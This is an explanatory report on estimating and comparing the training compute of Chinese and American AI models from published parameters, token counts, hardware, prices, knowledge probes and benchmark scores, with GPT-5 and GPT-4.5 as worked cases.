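# Comparing how Chinese and American AI models scale with compute when labs do not publish

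## Scaling laws and what Chinese and American labs publish

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it, especially computation. Researchers have fitted such formulas to large language models since about 2020, and developers use them to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat. In principle, scaling laws also allow a fair comparison between developers, by plotting capability against computation for each one and seeing whose curve is higher. But the American companies with the strongest models publish almost none of the computation figures needed for this comparison. Chinese developers publish more, though less than readers might expect from models described as "open".

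### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Processing each token takes a certain amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a public database of AI models, therefore multiplies the forward cost by three. That gives the standard approximation:

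C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, with repeated text counted each time the model trains on it. The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model processes at once, so the true figure is somewhat higher than 6ND for a model trained partly on very long documents.

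Most of the largest models whose design is public are mixture-of-experts models, which divide the bulk of their parameters into many blocks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. The number of parameters used for each token, called the active parameter count, is therefore much smaller than the total. N in C ≈ 6ND is the active count.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its current model series, includes both inputs to the formula, active parameters and training tokens. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, it gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

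Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from 2024, is dense, meaning that all 405 billion parameters work on every token. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) puts its training text at 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times that of V4-Pro. Yet *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on hardware for running large models, lists V4-Pro at 87.5% on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 405B at 73.3%. Methods improved a great deal in the roughly two years between the models, so compute alone does not determine capability, and any comparison between labs has to allow for release date.

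A comparison also has to account for what happens after the first stage of training. Developers first train a model on general text (pre-training), then refine it with examples and rewards (post-training). C ≈ 6ND normally covers only pre-training. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by post-training K3. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters and share one pre-training run. In the same study, scores also rose when a model was set to a higher reasoning effort, with no change in training.

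### From loss to benchmark scores

The quantity that pre-training pushes down is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give the two forms in common use:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

The constants h and e stand for the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. In the first formula, subtracting h and taking logarithms gives a straight line, log(L − h) = log c − γ log C. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by the same fraction; if γ were 0.05, the cut would be about 11%. In the second formula, the loss also depends on how compute is split between parameters and tokens. Two runs with equal C can end at different losses if one trained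 a model too large for its text, or a small model on too much text.

Developers find these constants by training many models of different sizes with one recipe. Outsiders cannot repeat that for another company's recipe. Losses are also hard to compare across companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Outsiders therefore compare models mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

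A benchmark score behaves differently from a loss because it has a floor and a ceiling. A weak model gets almost nothing right, and ten times the compute may barely change that. Further up, scores climb quickly, and near 100% they flatten again because few questions remain to be won. Plotted against log C, the result is an S-shaped curve, usually modelled with the logistic function:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(k + s log C))

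where y is the share of tasks solved. Rearranging gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = k + s log C

The left side is the log-odds of success, which has no upper limit. On this scale, the S-curve becomes a straight line with height k and slope s. Ruan and colleagues use the same relation for error rates, with a separate height and slope for each model family. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. For multiple-choice tests, analysts usually rescale the score first so that random guessing counts as zero.

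Converting scores to log-odds makes gaps near 100% look larger. Going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, because it halves the remaining errors. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, which carries Moonshot's own results, lists six leading models with scores from 91.0% to 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores look tied as percentages, but they span about 0.46 in log-odds, as much as the distance from 50% to 61%. The conversion magnifies noise by the same factor, though, so a few lucky answers near the ceiling can look like a real difference.

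A linear horizontal axis can also mislead, by making a steady gain per tenfold increase in compute look like a plateau. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 saved versions of one model, from 0.04 to 4.19 trillion tokens of pre-training. By 2.5 trillion tokens the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the last 1.7 trillion tokens added only 2.58 points. A steady gain per tenfold increase in compute would have produced much the same pattern, because the whole run spans about two tenfold increases and the stretch after 2.5 trillion tokens covers only about a fifth of one.

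DeepSeek's figures show how much a slope can vary by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the pre-trained V4-Flash scored 68.3% and V4-Pro, which used 3.9 times as much compute, scored 73.5%. That is a slope of roughly 0.43 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the scores were 30.1% and 55.2%, a slope of about 1.8. Some of that difference probably reflects V4-Pro's much larger total parameter count, which lets it store more facts. Because a slope measured on one benchmark reflects the benchmark as much as the developer, most comparisons combine many benchmarks into a capability index.

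### What the labs disclose

A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download its parameters. Outsiders can then count the parameters to find N and work out the model's design from the files. The files don't record D, the number of training tokens. They also don't record the hours of chip time, which would allow a separate estimate of compute from the hardware.

DeepSeek has published V4's weights, parameter counts and token counts, but the pre-training section of its report gives no hardware hours. Moonshot also disclosed parameter and token counts in 2025, when *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but no token count. The launch announcement, Kimi (2026), doesn't give one either, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes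 that Moonshot did not disclose the training data. The missing token count leaves K3's training compute uncertain. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, its training compute would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as V4-Pro's. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Even K3's parameter count was uncertain at first. Moonshot announced the model on July 16 and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, released its weights on July 27. Between those dates, the news article *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. Any compute figure based on that estimate would have been half the correct figure.

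The size of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is harder to determine. Z.ai's report on an earlier version, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, excluding the word embeddings and the output layer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates models' sizes from the obscure facts they can recall, lists an official 754 billion for GLM-5.1 and leaves the entry for GLM-5.2 blank.

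American labs publish much less. In July 2026 the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most figures on the size and compute of the leading models are not public. The article cites outside estimates that put GPT-5.6 near 3 trillion parameters and repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion. Even if both figures are right, they appear to be total parameter counts, and C ≈ 6ND requires active parameters.

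| Model (developer) | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Hardware hours | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | Not in the report's pre-training section | Public |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8T / 104B | Not on the model page or in the announcement | Not on the model page or in the announcement | Public |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Unconfirmed; GLM-5 had 744B / 40B | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Public |
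| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Closed |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Closed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Closed |

The American rows describe the flagship models of mid-2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced them with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The remark by scaling01 predates these newer models.

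A lab's nationality is only a rough guide to how open it is. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service, without releasing its weights, and scaling01 counts a later model in that line, Qwen3.7-Max, among the Chinese flagships. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also has no official size for Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo.

Some American labs also release open-weight models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among its open-weight comparisons and lists it at 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) cites the 2025 model card for gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released. These models help analysts work out how American methods scale, but they are not frontier models. At the frontier, an analyst usually knows N for the Chinese model, and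 sometimes D, but has to estimate both for the American one.

### Level, slope and position

For any one lab, the relation between compute and capability can be written as a straight line:

capability = level + slope × log C

If an American model scores higher than a Chinese one, the labs may be on different lines when score is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The American lab's line may be higher because it gets more out of the same compute, or steeper because it gains more from each tenfold increase. Alternatively, both labs may be on the same line, with the American one further along because it used more compute.

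If the Chinese lab obtained as many chips as its rival, the result would depend on which of these possibilities is true. If the labs share a line, the gap would close. If the American line is higher but parallel, a constant gap would remain. If the American line is steeper, the gap at equal compute would depend on the size of the runs, and above the point where the lines cross it would grow with scale. In that case, any difference in level has to be stated at a particular amount of compute.

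Moonshot says K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. If that holds at every scale, it is a rise in level, meaning K3's methods would reach a given capability with 40% of the compute K2's methods need. The figure is Moonshot's own and compares two of its own models, so it does not show how either compares with an American lab's models.

Chinese and American labs could differ in the level of their scaling curves, in the slope, or only in how far along the same curve they are. The more familiar measure, a lag in months, cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *DeepSeek-V4* places its strongest model roughly 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning tests, but either less compute or less efficient methods could produce that delay. Comparing one model from each lab is not enough either, because a curve of any slope can pass through a single point.

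## Estimating the training compute of an undisclosed model

Outsiders can estimate a model's undisclosed training compute in five ways. Roughly from most to least reliable, they can calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the model's design, calculate it from the chips and training time, infer the model's size from its price and speed, infer its size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts, or work backwards from its benchmark scores. All five estimate only the final training run, which produced the released model, and leave out earlier experiments.

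Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". Each label represents a 90% interval, which extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for a Confident estimate, 10 for a Likely one and 31 for a Speculative one. A Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a nearly thousandfold range.

Epoch AI labels an entry Confident if the developer reported the details or if the estimate needs only a modest assumption. It uses Likely when more details are missing, and Speculative when the analyst has little more than credible ranges for the training time and hardware. The label reflects the least certain of compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. The labels also depend on judgement. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as a typical Speculative case, but its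 data table lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks it Likely.

### Counting from the design

If an analyst knows the active parameters and the training tokens, the formula C ≈ 6ND does most of the work. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and labels the figure "Confident". The two numbers differ by about 3%, far less than the margin of error for that label.

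A more detailed method is to count operations layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. One forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, and multiplying by three to include the backward passes gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula, applied to all 210 million parameters, gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, which is 36% too high. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Looking up these numbers requires no multiplication. The short formula is more accurate for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, because embedding tables make up a much smaller share of the total.

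Post-training now causes a larger error. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 18% more than V3. It estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning version of K2, and labels that estimate "Likely". The parameter and token counts Moonshot published for K2 give only 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If post-training accounts for the whole difference, it added about 40%.

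Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that pre-training once took about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models. The balance shifted around September 2024, when developers found ways to train models to reason at length before they answer. The article includes an estimate that labs were scaling up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch did not expect to last much more than a year. For a recent reasoning model, the formula therefore gives a lower limit on training compute, and the analyst rarely knows how far the true figure exceeds it.

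### Counting from the chips

The second method ignores the model's design and multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip's maker advertises. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% of peak speed as the typical utilisation in large runs.

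Its worked example is iGPT-L, a version of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 × 10¹² operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, the calculation is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

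OpenAI reported neither the utilisation nor the number format, so Epoch assumed both. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². The format can matter more, because the same chip runs faster on shorter numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers used one V100 for a week, missing details about the number format and the chip's specialised circuits could change the estimate by a factor of four.

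When it can use either method, Epoch prefers to estimate compute from the model's design, because utilisation is usually a guess. One advantage of the hardware method is that its estimate includes post-training if the reported chip hours do.

Leading American labs seldom publish chip hours, but their executives sometimes mention training costs. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per hour, roughly the market price for renting an Nvidia H100, $30 million buys 15 million chip hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation those hours amount to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI used the same comments to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure in its data table, 3.3 × 10²⁵, is the geometric mean of the two ends. An estimate based on a remark about cost is therefore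 uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, assuming the remark refers to the whole final run.

### Price, speed and the case of GPT-5

A model's price and response time both contain information about its size. A company that sells access to a model has to publish the price, and any customer can time the replies.

Price is the simpler of the two. Reading one token of a prompt takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. A chip with peak speed P and utilisation u can therefore read 3,600uP / 2N tokens in an hour. If the chip costs p dollars an hour and the company charges q dollars per token without making a loss, then

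N ≤ 3,600 u P q / 2p

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $0.625 per million input tokens for batch jobs, a discounted service for customers who can wait. On H100s at $2 an hour, with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 50% utilisation, that price would cover the compute for a model with at most about 280 billion active parameters. If an analyst instead assumes Nvidia's newer GB200 hardware, with 4-bit numbers, a peak of 10¹⁶ operations per second, 60% utilisation and $8 an hour, the limit triples to about 840 billion. The true size could be well below either limit because OpenAI's profit margin is unknown.

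Speed is harder to interpret. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory at each step. When a mixture-of-experts model serves many customers at once, different customers' tokens need different experts, so the chips read most of the weights. Speed therefore depends more on total parameters than on active ones. It also depends on how many chips share the work, so a fast model may be small, or it may be large and run on more chips.

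A model's design also affects its speed. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a September 2026 test in which researchers timed four models on prompts of increasing length. The wait for the first token grew with the square of the prompt length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Anyone comparing waiting times on long prompts to judge size would mistake some of that difference for a difference in size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the uncertainty of size estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more.

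Even a good estimate of N leaves the number of training tokens unknown. If GPT-5 was trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi K2's total) and 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro's), the two limits on N give a training compute between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and labels that figure "Speculative".

Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 was a fairly small training run, basing this less on price than on how OpenAI trained the model. It estimates that the new reasoning methods could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. To illustrate, it supposes that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance with only $20 million of pre-training.

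That shows OpenAI could have used less compute, but not why it would choose to. Epoch's explanation is time pressure. Post-training a very large model is slow because the model has to work through many practice tasks. It also needs experiments and specially made data that OpenAI probably didn't have enough of. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and the market had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Epoch also mentions lower serving costs as a possible motive but is unsure how much they mattered.

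The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark, so the argument is better evidence of which model used more compute than of how much either used. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, and its central estimates for the two differ by a factor of nearly six. Extrapolating from earlier GPT models would have badly overestimated GPT-5's compute. The news outlet Transformer notes in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, 15 times Epoch's estimate.

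The remaining error makes comparisons between American and Chinese models uncertain. Epoch's central estimates put GPT-5's training compute at 19 times DeepSeek-V3's. If the two errors are independent and as wide as Epoch's labels allow, the 90% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 700. The labels alone therefore don't establish that GPT-5 used more compute, though OpenAI's resources make the bottom of the range implausible.

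### What a model knows

Experiments have found that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows many unrelated facts has to be large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, uses this relation to estimate a model's size from how many facts it knows.

Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The harder ones ask, for example, what year a little-known museum or bridge opened, or what a computer scientist with few citations works on. A model cannot work out such answers by reasoning. For questions about researchers, it must also name one correct paper, system, employer or co-author to get full credit, so a lucky guess at the field isn't enough.

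Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into a tier if that tier's reference model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not. A later check for ambiguous names removed another 89 questions, leaving 1,311.

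Li then ran 201 models from 27 developers. For 93 of them, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the size was public and the weights were open. Accuracy among these models rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to accuracy, and size explains 91% of the variation. Inverting the formula gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its accuracy. To test this, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and predicted the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three of the true size. The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

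Reasoning tests would be a poor way to estimate a model's size because small models keep getting better at them. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while accuracy on Li's questions about obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of equal size from 2024 and 2026 answer about the same number of these questions correctly, so the same line relating accuracy to size can be used for both.

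Among closed models, GPT-5 is estimated at about 2.0 trillion parameters (interval 0.6 to 6.3 trillion), Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) and GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1). Only two of the models used to fit the line have known sizes above about 1 trillion, so these estimates are less certain than their intervals suggest. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max offers a partial check. Li's estimate is 606 billion parameters, while Epoch AI describes the model as being on the scale of 1 trillion. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is well inside the interval.

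Because the slope is flat, the method is sensitive to anything besides knowledge that affects accuracy. One percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by 16%. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason before answering raised its accuracy by 17.3 points, which on this line corresponds to a model 12 times larger, although its weights were the same. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. Among the open models, the line gives 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion.

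For estimating compute there is a more basic difficulty. The method measures total parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert stores facts, whether or not a given token passes through it. Among the 41 such models in the calibration set, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active parameters explained 41%. Training compute depends on the active parameters, and the two counts can point in opposite directions:

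| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 15.6% | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 9.4% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | 4.3% | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The compute figure for V4-Pro comes from 6ND, and the others come from Epoch AI's data table. Meta's Maverick has nearly four times as many parameters as Scout, yet it took about half the compute, because Meta trained Scout on more tokens.

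The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is uncertain in three inputs. Total size is uncertain by a factor of 3.2 either way. The active share in the table ranges from 3.1% to 15.6%, a factor of about 2.3 either side of the middle. Training tokens range from 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 to about 40 trillion for Scout, calculated from Scout's compute and active parameters, which is a factor of 1.6 either side of the middle. Taking the middle of each range gives 138 billion active parameters, 24 trillion tokens and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

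If the three errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 4.5, so GPT-5's compute would be between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all three are in the same direction, the factor is nearly 12. Epoch's figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls in the upper part of the narrower range. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's choices resembling those of developers who publish their designs. A dense model, or one with a much smaller share of active parameters, would fall outside the range.

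### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When nothing else is available, an analyst can ask how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores. Under the log-odds relation between score and compute, a benchmark score y corresponds to

log C = (ln(y / (1 − y)) − k) / s

where k and s are the height and slope that fit models with known compute. Epoch AI used this approach for leading models of 2024. It collected scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA and fitted an S-shaped curve to each test. It then read off the compute at which each curve reached the undisclosed model's score and took the median across tests. Because methods improve over time, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

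Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, leaving each model out of the fit when estimating its compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which used 3.0 × 10²⁴, and 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴.

Imputing a model's compute from its scores is competitive in accuracy with guessing it from the model's size. The method still ranks last because its errors depend on the model's efficiency, which is what a comparison of labs is meant to measure. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored as well as typical models with 4.6 times its compute, so an analyst who knew its true compute would call it 4.6 times as efficient as those models. An analyst using the imputed compute would find its efficiency exactly average, because the method assigns each model the compute an average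 model would have needed for the same scores.

The problem remains even if only one side of a comparison has imputed compute. Suppose an analyst calculates a Chinese model's compute from its design and imputes an American rival's from benchmark scores. The American model then sits on the fitted curve by construction. Any difference in efficiency is therefore between the Chinese model and the models used to fit the curve, and it contains no information about how the American lab trains. For this reason, Epoch AI warns users to exclude imputed figures from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can.

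Newer models add two more difficulties. A model built with better methods than the models used to fit the curve will seem to have used more compute than it did, which is why Epoch AI declined to impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models such as o1, because their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method is of little use for them.

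### Three figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without stating its size or training compute. Published estimates differ by a factor of 62.

| Source | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI, data table | 3.8 × 10²⁶, marked Likely | Not given in the table |
| Academic dataset from MIT | 10^27.6, or 4.0 × 10²⁷ | Outside estimates of parameters and tokens |

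The lowest figure, the older of Epoch's two, was imputed from GPT-4.5's scores by assuming ordinary efficiency. This method underestimates compute when a model performs poorly for its size, as GPT-4.5 did. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If the estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ is right, the imputed figure was too low by a factor of six and made GPT-4.5 look more efficient than it was.

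The hardware evidence supports the middle figure. To estimate what OpenAI spent on the model, Epoch AI assumed it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. If each H100 peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the low ends of both ranges and 30% utilisation give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The high ends and 50% utilisation give 7 × 10²⁶.

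The highest figure, 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a statistical study of 809 models. It is hard to reconcile with this hardware, because 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would need more than 900 days to perform that many operations. Using 8-bit numbers would double the chip's peak speed, but the run would still take about 460 days. The figure is also eight times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run. It falls just above the range that the label "Likely" allows around Epoch's estimate, even though that range spans a factor of 100.

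For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.AI, the only source they could find. They acknowledge that these counts are very uncertain. When they repeated their analysis without them, compute remained the main explanation for progress at the frontier. But the size of some of their results depends on their compute estimate for GPT-4.5. They report that compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their sample, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. With Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, the rise would be about 480-fold, and GPT-4.5 would look roughly ten times as compute-efficient as it does in their data.

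## Final run, development budget or national total: which compute is held equal

Most of the compute that OpenAI paid for in developing GPT-4.5 went to work other than the final training run. "Equal compute" can therefore mean that two labs used the same amount in the final run, used the same amount in all the research behind the released model, or had access to equally large stocks of chips. American labs are ahead on all three measures, but their lead ranges from about 7-fold to more than 30-fold.

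Which compute to hold equal depends on the question. Final-run compute should be held equal when comparing how good labs' training recipes are. Development compute also includes the compute used to find those recipes. Total compute access limits what a lab or country can do next, including how many customers it can serve.

### How fast final runs have grown

Epoch AI compared the growth of final training runs inside and outside China, using a snapshot of its database from 7 January 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it was headquartered in China. From each group it took the models that ranked among the ten largest at the time, then kept only language and multimodal models. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 from the rest of the world, not just the United States.

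Since late 2021, training compute has grown 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold a year for the others, so the gap has widened by about two thirds each year. Epoch calculated that Chinese models would need about two years to reach the level the others had reached by January 2025, which implies a gap of about 8.4-fold at their growth rate of 2.9-fold a year.

These rates depend on how Epoch drew the trend lines. A different rule for choosing between possible fits gives 3.5-fold a year for China and 4.3-fold elsewhere. Under that rule, the delay is about a year and a half and the gap is about 6.5-fold. Counting only the largest model at each date gives rates of 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold. The gap widens in all three versions, but their projections quickly diverge. Extending both trends by two years, to January 2027, gives a gap of about 23-fold on Epoch's preferred fit and 10-fold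 on the first alternative.

Individual models released since then don't settle the matter. GPT-5 used about 7 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Epoch's central estimate, while xAI's Grok 4 used about 50 times as much. Both American models are older than V4-Pro.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Final-run figures also omit a growing part of the compute used to develop a model. The estimate C ≈ 6ND normally covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation.

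In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is about 8N per token. If it discards three of every four attempts, each token it trains on takes 4 × 2N + 6N = 14N. Using a large model as the grader adds more. To include all this, an analyst would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were, which developers seldom disclose.

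Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per FLOP than pre-training, because chips run further below peak speed when a model is generating text. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 5% of peak speed, the same number of operations takes five times as many chip hours as at 25%.

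Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. Suppose a developer uses a model with 49 billion active parameters, as many as V4-Pro has, to write a trillion tokens for training a model with 13 billion, as many as V4-Flash has:

Writing the text: 2 × 49 billion × 1 trillion = 9.8 × 10²² FLOP

Training on it: 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

The smaller model's 6ND counts only the compute used to train it, not the compute used to generate its training text. If the developer keeps one generated token in five, generating the text takes 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than six times as much as the training. If a rival's model generates the text, those operations run on the rival's chips and don't appear in the developer's compute.

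### Development budgets at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs cost about $500 million in total, counting the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video generator Sora Turbo. The other 90% of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

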